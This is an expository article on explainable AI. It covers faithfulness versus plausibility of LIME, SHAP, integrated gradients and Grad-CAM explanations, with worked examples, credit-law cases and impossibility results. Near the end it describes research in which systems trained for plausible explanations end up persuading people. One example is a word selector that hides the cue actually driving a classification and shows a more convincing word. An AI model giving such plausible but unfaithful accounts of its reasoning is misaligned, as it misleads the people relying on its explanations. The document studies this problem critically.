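# Faithfulness and plausibility in explainable AI: when explanations from LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are useful although unfaithful

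## What faithful, plausible and useful mean for an explanation

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Many of their methods, including the widely used LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, are applied to a trained model. They give an account of which parts of the input mattered to one output, such as a refused loan or the label on a photograph. This account can convince its reader and still misdescribe what the model computed. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, partly because by a "good explanation" they may mean one that is faithful to the model, plausible to its reader, or useful for some purpose.

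A dispute over a telephone contract in Austria involved all of these. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low. When she asked for an explanation, the company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and a second court, in Vienna, had to decide what further information the company must give her. According to the judgment on BAILII, an online library of case law, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong, because it showed her credit standing as very good, whereas the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

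The company's account is faithful if the system really reached its result in that way. The Vienna court doubted that it had, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the customer was entitled to enough information to check. The account is plausible if it sounds convincing. "Equal weighting" sounds reasonable, even fair, though it is odd that a customer with a good score was refused. The account is useful if the customer can act on it. She could not tell which entry to dispute, or what change would have got her the contract.

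The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way the person can understand, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The judges also noted that the phrase they had to interpret, "meaningful information", varies between language versions of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for useful, the Romanian version uses a word for relevant, and the English and German words can suggest that the information is either understandable or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. An explanation method may well deliver one of these qualities without the others, even though a law can require them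 all.

### The basic terms

A *black box* is a model that works in a way people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible causes: the model is too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner keeps it secret. Dun & Bradstreet claimed its formula was a trade secret, so the formula was a black box to the customer even if it was simple. A deep neural network is usually a black box even to the engineers who built it.

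A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. It is often a *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature by its importance to one output. For an image, where the features are pixels or patches of pixels, a *saliency map* displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one input. LIME fits a surrogate near one input and takes the feature scores from it. SHAP divides an output among the features using a rule from game theory.

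*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents how the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Usefulness* is how much the explanation improves a particular person's performance on a particular task, so it can't be measured until both are specified. For example, a list of reasons that shows a loan applicant which debt to pay off may be no help to an auditor looking for discrimination.

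Usefulness is also different from approval, because a person can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The survey *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) groups user satisfaction, user trust and the joint performance of human and machine under "persuasibility". Of these measures, only joint performance is evidence of usefulness.

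### Matching a model's outputs without describing its computation

*Output fidelity* is the share of test inputs *x* for which a surrogate *g* gives the same output as the model *f*, so that *g(x) = f(x)*. A surrogate with 99% output fidelity can still be unfaithful, because it may use different features from the model to reach the same outputs.

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years and considers nothing else, and that in the lender's records all of these people rent their homes while everyone who has stayed longer owns one. The surrogate "refuse tenants" then matches the model on every record. Its output fidelity is 100%, but it relies on a feature the model never used. The two rules would give different results for a tenant of ten years or a homeowner who moved in last month, but the records contain no such people, so further tests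 on the same records will not reveal the difference. Matching outputs show which features the model's output depends on only if the match also holds for combinations of features that never appear in the data. Even then, two programs may produce identical outputs by different steps.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two features. A surrogate that uses race could therefore match the predictions well and still be wrong about how COMPAS makes them. Because COMPAS is secret, this is only a possibility, but it means we can't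 infer that two models use the same features from the fact that their predictions match. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. These summaries can still be useful, since it is worth knowing that a tool's predictions correlate with race whether or not race is one of its inputs.

Researchers check outputs far more often than the computation behind them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 sources that propose ways to score explanations. For surrogates, it lists 34 sources that compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's, and three that compare how the two produce those outputs.

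### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

An explanation can be incomplete, omitting part of what the model did, or incorrect, attributing to the model something it did not do. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, borrow from the courtroom oath, calling a correct explanation "nothing but the truth" and a complete one "the whole truth".

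American credit law lets lenders leave a good deal out of an explanation, but not include anything false. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

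Even true reasons can be selected in more than one way. The CFPB accepts several methods of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 12 for existing debts. If people who just passed average 14 and 20, the shortfalls are 4 and 8, and debts come first. If all applicants average 22 and 21, the shortfalls are 12 and 9, and residence comes first. Both orderings describe the same score accurately, but an applicant who sees only one list can't tell which group the lender used for comparison.

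Saliency maps can mislead by omission. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may accurately show which part of the picture the network uses, but they leave out what it does with that part, so a viewer who sees only the husky map will probably assume that the network has recognised a dog.

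Dembinsky and colleagues decline to score correctness and completeness separately because, they argue, an explanation misrepresents the model whether it drops a key feature or adds an irrelevant one. This argument is persuasive for heat maps, where people naturally assume that an unmarked region did not matter. It is less persuasive when whoever writes the explanation makes clear that something is missing, for example in a letter that offers "principal reasons" and so does not imply that there were no others.

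### Where the vocabulary came from

Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished transparency, where people understand how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful about a model without revealing its mechanism. He also warned that people who tune explanations to please their audience might produce "misleading but plausible explanations", deliberately or not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* therefore already contrasts plausible with faithful explanations, but does not yet define them as a pair of terms.

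Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguished descriptive from persuasive strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy makes an explanation as faithful to the model as its form, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user. By this definition even simplification is persuasive, and Herman gives the example of cutting a tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it. Herman worried about relying on user studies to choose methods. Because people understand and trust what matches their expectations, the field may come to favour explanations that fit users' beliefs over ones that fit the model. The overview *Explaining Explanations* (2018) repeated the warning.

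Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) most clearly define faithfulness and plausibility, the two terms now in common use, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process language. They credit earlier work for both words and trace "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. By Herman's definition, a persuasive strategy has sacrificed some fidelity, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties, so an explanation may have both, either or neither.

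Other names remain in circulation:

| Work | Term nearest to faithfulness | Term nearest to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Herman | fidelity; "descriptive" | "persuasive" |
| *Explaining Explanations* | completeness | interpretability |
| *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* | fidelity | persuasibility |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithfulness | plausibility |
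| Nauta and colleagues | correctness | coherence |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | fidelity | plausibility |

Two of these words have more than one meaning in the literature. *Explaining Explanations* uses "completeness" for how accurate an explanation is, and contrasts it with how understandable it is, whereas Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model an explanation covers. "Fidelity" is more confusing, because some writers use it to mean that a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's, and others to mean that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. The lender's surrogate illustrates this difference.

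### How the properties come apart

An explanation can be faithful but implausible. The CFPB gives the example of a scoring system that marks an applicant down for the age of their car. If that was a principal reason for the lender's decision, the lender must disclose it, even though the applicant may not see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. Nauta and colleagues warn that if a model has learnt nonsense from flawed data, a truthful explanation of it will also be nonsensical, and the reader may well blame the explanation.

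An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a second model puts the strategy into words. The designers trained the second model on human players' explanations, so its sentences sound like a player's reasoning. Nothing in that training checked whether they matched how the first model actually chose its moves.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show it. A system marks the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions about when to rely on the system. None of the highlights shows what led to the answer, and the benefit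 comes entirely from a hidden signal about whether the answer is correct. A green or red light would have worked as well. The case is artificial, since a designer would rarely have such a signal to hide, but it shows that better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Lipton gives a more ordinary example, a diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases. The doctor may learn something from them even if they don't explain how the model works.

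### Four views

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what to ask of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg put faithfulness first. They argue that when someone will take an explanation as an account of the model, as a judge might when weighing a prediction of reoffending, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Rudin would avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by replacing black boxes with *inherently interpretable models*, whose form is restricted enough for people to follow the computation itself. Some philosophers reply that scientists learn a great deal from *idealisations*, deliberate falsehoods such as a plane without friction, and that an unfaithful explanation may help people understand a model in much the same way. Others would judge an explanation by its effect on decisions. If loan officers who see an explanation make sounder loans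 than those who do not, that counts in its favour, even if it is unfaithful.

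## How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work and where they depart from the model

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all reduce a model's behaviour to one number per feature, which can't capture everything the model does with that feature. What the number leaves out or gets wrong depends on how the method calculates it. This is easy to see in models small enough to check by hand.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model that predicts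 the outputs from which parts were on. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. Each has the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the *kernel width*, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only K parts to have a coefficient. It chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

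Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the model, *z* is an altered copy of the input and *z′* marks each of its parts as on (1) or off (0). The sum measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the input. Ω is a complexity penalty, which in this version is zero if *g* uses up to K parts and infinite if it uses more. A more complicated *g* could usually imitate *f* better, so LIME gives up some faithfulness for readability by design.

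LIME's explanation can still be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learnt a quirk of the dataset.

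A linear model fits some simple rules poorly. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two features *a* and *b* are both on, and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to all four possible inputs, weighted equally, is *a*/2 + *b*/2 − 1/4.

| a | b | Model (a AND b) | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Switching on *a* raises the model's output by 1 if *b* is on and by 0 if *b* is off, and the slope of 1/2 is the average of the two. Neither feature has any effect without the other, but someone who sees a weight of 1/2 for each will probably think that either one gets the output halfway to 1. The model "a OR b" has the same two slopes, with an intercept of +1/4, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether the output requires both features or just one.

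The proximity weights help with this, but they make the answer depend on the kernel width. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and each feature switched off cuts a copy's weight tenfold. The slopes for AND rise to about 0.91 and those for OR fall to about 0.09, which separates the two models. The fit now mostly reflects the effect of switching off one feature while the other stays on, which changes AND's output to 0 but leaves OR's at 1. However, the slopes for OR now suggest that neither feature matters much, although its output would be 0 if both were off.

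No width is obviously right. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME on tabular data, finds that the coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's partial derivatives, but that their size also depends on the width. An unlucky width can give an important feature a coefficient of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds the same cancellation, and also proves that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. So on tabular data, LIME is more likely to miss a feature the model used than to give weight to one it didn't use.

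On images, LIME's weights also depend on how it switches off a patch. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if LIME paints patches black and the image model is linear, the weight of a patch is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by the model's coefficient for that pixel. A patch that is already black therefore gets zero weight, even if the model is more sensitive there than anywhere else. This accurately describes what the patch contributed to this output, but it is misleading for a person who wants to know where the model would react if something appeared.

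Ribeiro and colleagues knew about some of these limits. They point out that the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", and that a model that curves sharply even near the input may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the equally weighted AND example, the linear model accounts for two thirds of the variation in the output, so the user would at least see that the explanation is incomplete.

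### SHAP

SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and credit each with the change in the expected output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a model with M features, the score of feature *i* is

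φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula by three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the scores plus the expected output when no features are known equal the model's output. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. Once the rule for absent features is fixed, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a fuller proof that needs only restricted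 forms of consistency and symmetry.

LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. The earlier linear fit predicted 3/4 at (1, 1), where the model outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces the proximity weights. This set puts infinite weight on the copies where every part is on or every part is off, so the linear fit must match the model exactly at both of those points. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP.

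For AND, SHAP's scores add up to the correct output but don't show that both features are needed. Let 0 stand for an absent feature. At (1, 1), the first feature added changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over both orders. For OR, the first feature raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 1/2. The three properties determine how to divide the credit fairly, but they don't require the scores to show how the features work together.

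### The choice of baseline

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP needs a *baseline*, the value or distribution of values that stands in for whatever is absent. For the same AND model at (1, 1), here is how the scores change with the baseline:

| Baseline | Score for a | Score for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The four inputs, equally likely | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

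All of these are correct Shapley values, but they measure the output against different baselines, much as a lender's list of principal reasons depends on which applicants it uses for comparison. When the baseline is (1, 0), *b* gets all the credit because *a* has the same value in the input and the baseline. When the baseline is the average over the four inputs, the scores explain only the rise from the average output of 1/4.

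*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. The theorem picks out one way to divide the credit in a given game, but many games can represent the same model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight variants with fraud analysts, lists baselines that range from a single fixed value to samples of cases that the model decided differently.

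### True to the model or true to the data

The sharpest dispute over baselines concerns correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate it with a model that uses only x₁ and outputs its value. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input is (1, 1).

SHAP can draw values for the absent features in two ways. *Independent* sampling draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. *Conditional* sampling draws only from cases that match the known features. The expected outputs are:

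| Features known | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent sampling, fixing x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. With conditional sampling, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole rise of 1/2. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 1/4, so half the credit goes to a feature the model never uses. In the earlier lender example, conditional SHAP would likewise blame tenancy and a short stay equally, although the lender's model never uses tenancy.

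Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling, but because this is hard to compute, they often approximated it with independent sampling. Janzing and colleagues argue that the original definition is wrong and that SHAP should use independent sampling. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so the way to find the effect of one input is to set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. They worry that researchers who try to improve SHAP by making the sampling conditional will make it worse.

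The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave them non-zero scores. Conditional SHAP also gives every feature the same score when a patient's value for each feature is unique in the dataset. Any one value then identifies the patient, so whichever feature is considered first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders makes the scores equal.

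One drawback of independent sampling is that it can combine values that never occur together, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. This does no harm here because the model ignores x₂. But a complicated model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the scores will include that behaviour. They will still be faithful to the model, but perhaps to how it behaves on inputs that never occur in practice.

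*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two kinds of sampling depends on what the scores are for. Someone refused a loan needs scores that are true to the model, since changing a feature the model doesn't use will not help. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease is less interested in any one model, and may prefer scores that are true to the data and give credit to every informative gene.

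They ran an experiment for each case. In the first, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they took the features in the order given by independent sampling. This result was close to guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear in the features. For a linear model, a feature's score from independent sampling exactly equals the change from resetting that feature to its average.

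In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent scores. The conditional scores were unfaithful to the extent that they credited genes the model didn't use, but they were more useful for learning which genes affected the response. Chen and colleagues also tried independent scores with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so that an explanation can credit those genes without departing from the model.

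Correlated features are a problem even when the only goal is to describe the model faithfully. In the copied-feature example, a second model that reads x₂ instead of x₁ would fit the data equally well, and retraining might produce either. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them or leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way.

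### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to one image I₀ its score for a class is approximately

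S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where *w* is the gradient of the score at I₀. The map shows the absolute value of *w* for each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. A bright pixel is one that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. Because the map drops the sign, it can't show whether making the pixel brighter would help or hurt the class.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a slightly different x would give the same output. But the output is 1 only because x is far from 0, so a person who reads the zero as "x did not matter" would be wrong.

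Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of the gradient for feature i along the line)

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The score is the average slope, 1/2, times the distance, 2, which gives 1, the full rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that using 20 to 300 points along the line usually came within 5% of the exact answer.

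The baseline for an image is often an all-black picture. The formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the network recognised the object by its black markings.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even with the same baseline. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers, so it outputs 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Because x₁ is the smaller number along that line, it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. SHAP raises one number at a time and averages over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both numbers have risen, so each gets 1/2. Both answers are correct under their own definitions of credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

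"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, requires a method to give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same outputs for every input. This stops irrelevant details of the implementation from affecting the explanation, but it also means that integrated gradients can only describe how a network's output depends on its input, not the steps inside the network. SHAP has the same limit.

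Grad-CAM does use the inside of the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, a common kind of image model. The layers of these networks produce *feature maps*, grids that record how strongly the network detected some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score at every location in the feature maps of a late layer. It averages these gradients over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, which they stretch over the picture.

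Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map, which can highlight places the network did not use. Suppose a feature map has two locations, both with value 1, and the class score is twice the first value and ignores the second. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies both locations by 1 and highlights them equally. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each location by its own gradient, which gives 2 and 0. They prove that their method highlights only locations that raised the class score, provided the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the method uses the last convolutional layer. For networks that average each feature map before that final layer, the two methods produce the same picture, because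 the gradient is the same at every location in a map.

Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's highlights were often bigger and smoother than the faithful ones. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but their method shows that it also used other parts of the picture. The unfaithful map is probably more plausible, since people expect a network to rely on the plant.

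Setting negative values to zero also makes the map incomplete, because it removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only the features that support a class, and they report that the maps were worse at locating objects without this step. That is a fair reason if the aim is to find objects, but it judges the map by how well it matches what people see in the picture, and a faithful map should sometimes differ from what people see.

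### What the scores mean

| Method | What a score measures |
|---|---|
| LIME | The slope for one part of the input in the best simple linear fit to the model near that input |
| SHAP | A feature's average contribution, over all orders, to the difference between this output and the baseline output |
| Plain gradient | How fast the output changes as the feature changes very slightly |
| Integrated gradients | A feature's share of the change in output along a straight line from the baseline |
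| Grad-CAM | The strength of the patterns detected at a location, weighted by how much each pattern matters on average across the image |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, which researchers should report with the scores. Differences in these assumptions help explain why methods often rank the features of the same input differently.

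People usually want to know how a model's output would change if an input changed, which the table does not show. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would improve her chances, and a hospital wants to know whether a model's diagnosis would change if a watermark disappeared from an X-ray. A positive score does not necessarily mean that more of a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the feature makes no difference.

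### When scores do no better than guessing

SHAP and integrated gradients do not in general support either reading. For example, suppose one model of a single feature x outputs x, and another outputs 3x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so SHAP and integrated gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, as their gradients of 1 and −1 show.

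In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turn this into a general theorem that covers every *complete* and *linear* method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

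The theorem requires two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not.

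Suppose a user has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with income near the applicant's current income, or that it falls. The user may apply any rule at all to the scores. *Specificity* is the chance of accepting the first possibility when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of detecting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

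specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches 1. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the input and any score, and construct a model that has both by adjusting what it does further from the input. A user therefore can't tell from the score which behaviour the model has.

SHAP meets the requirements in the theorem, and meeting them is what makes its scores uninformative about the user's question. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not show that the scores are miscalculated. Someone who wants to know how the gap between this output and the baseline output divides among the features can still learn that from SHAP.

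A more serious doubt is that trained networks may never bend as awkwardly as the worst-case model, so it may not tell us much about them. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of very simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time, usually by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed.

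SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, possibly because the networks had learnt nearly linear rules from them. On images, every method was close to chance. The image results are weaker evidence because the experiments tested single pixels, while people read saliency maps by region. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features.

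These findings fit with the loan experiment of Chen and colleagues, where SHAP scores helped applicants lower their predicted risk, because the model was linear on the log-odds scale and the theorem does not apply to linear models. The findings are more worrying for practical uses such as a clinical-trial analysis that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival.

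A user with a specific question can instead change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take for a watermark of ten pixels, if the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user has to know which features to test.

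## The view that an explanation must first be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg base their argument on the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and believes it shows how the model reached that prediction. Suppose the explanation lists his earlier convictions, but the prediction came mostly from his age. The judge checks the convictions, finds them correct, and trusts the prediction more. She never asks whether his age should count against him, because she doesn't know that it did. The convincing explanation leaves her worse off than a nonsensical one, which would have made her suspicious, or none at all, in which case she would know that she was missing the reason for the prediction.

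Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give a similar example from lending, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. An applicant who stayed in a bad job to improve her chances would gain nothing. They also warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation, unlike the model, matches what the doctor already believes. However, they don't rank unfaithfulness first among the seven faults they list, which include irrelevance and instability.

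People who rank faithfulness first can accept that an explanation should also be clear and relevant. But they claim that these qualities can't make up for unfaithfulness when the reader will take the explanation as an account of the model.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg propose five guidelines for researchers who test explanations. The first is to say which property they are testing. The second is not to ask people how good an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings therefore measure plausibility.

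The third guideline rules out comparing explanations with human "gold labels", such as the words that an annotator marked as the reason for an answer. These labels record what a model ought to use, but a model that makes a mistake may well have used something else, and a faithful explanation has to show that. The fourth is not to accept that a model is inherently interpretable just because its developers say so. The fifth is not to treat better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can be useful but unfaithful, as the earlier heat map was.

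Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that grading explanations against human labels can be badly misleading. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits with 79.51% accuracy. Such a model has an exact explanation, since each pixel adds its weight times its value to a digit's score. This explanation scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a test that counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. They then changed the weights so that the top-left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model's answers stayed the same because all ten scores rose equally, and the explanation was still exact, but its Pointing Game result fell to 0%.

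A defender of the Pointing Game could answer that the corner pixel has no effect on which digit the model predicts, so an explanation of that prediction should leave it out. But the Pointing Game would also give 0% to an exact explanation of a model whose prediction did depend on the corner.

When researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against, they can build a model whose workings they know, as Wang and Wang did, or plant a feature in the training data and check that the model relies on it. Several of the experiments below use planted features.

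### Plausibility as an incentive to persuade

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and argue that trying to make explanations plausible is an ethical problem. People explain things to learn, check someone's understanding, teach, assign blame, or justify themselves and persuade. Persuasion serves the person who explains, but someone who asks why a model gave an answer wants to understand the decision, whether or not it is correct. Training a system to produce plausible explanations rewards it for persuading people even when its answer is wrong.

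They illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." One component selects words from the review, and a second classifies the review as positive or negative from those words alone. The designers trained the selector to choose words that people would give as reasons. In the training data, "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so the selector in effect classifies this review as negative. But people would not give "Iran" as a reason, so the selector passes on "disappointed" instead, and the second component classifies the review as negative.

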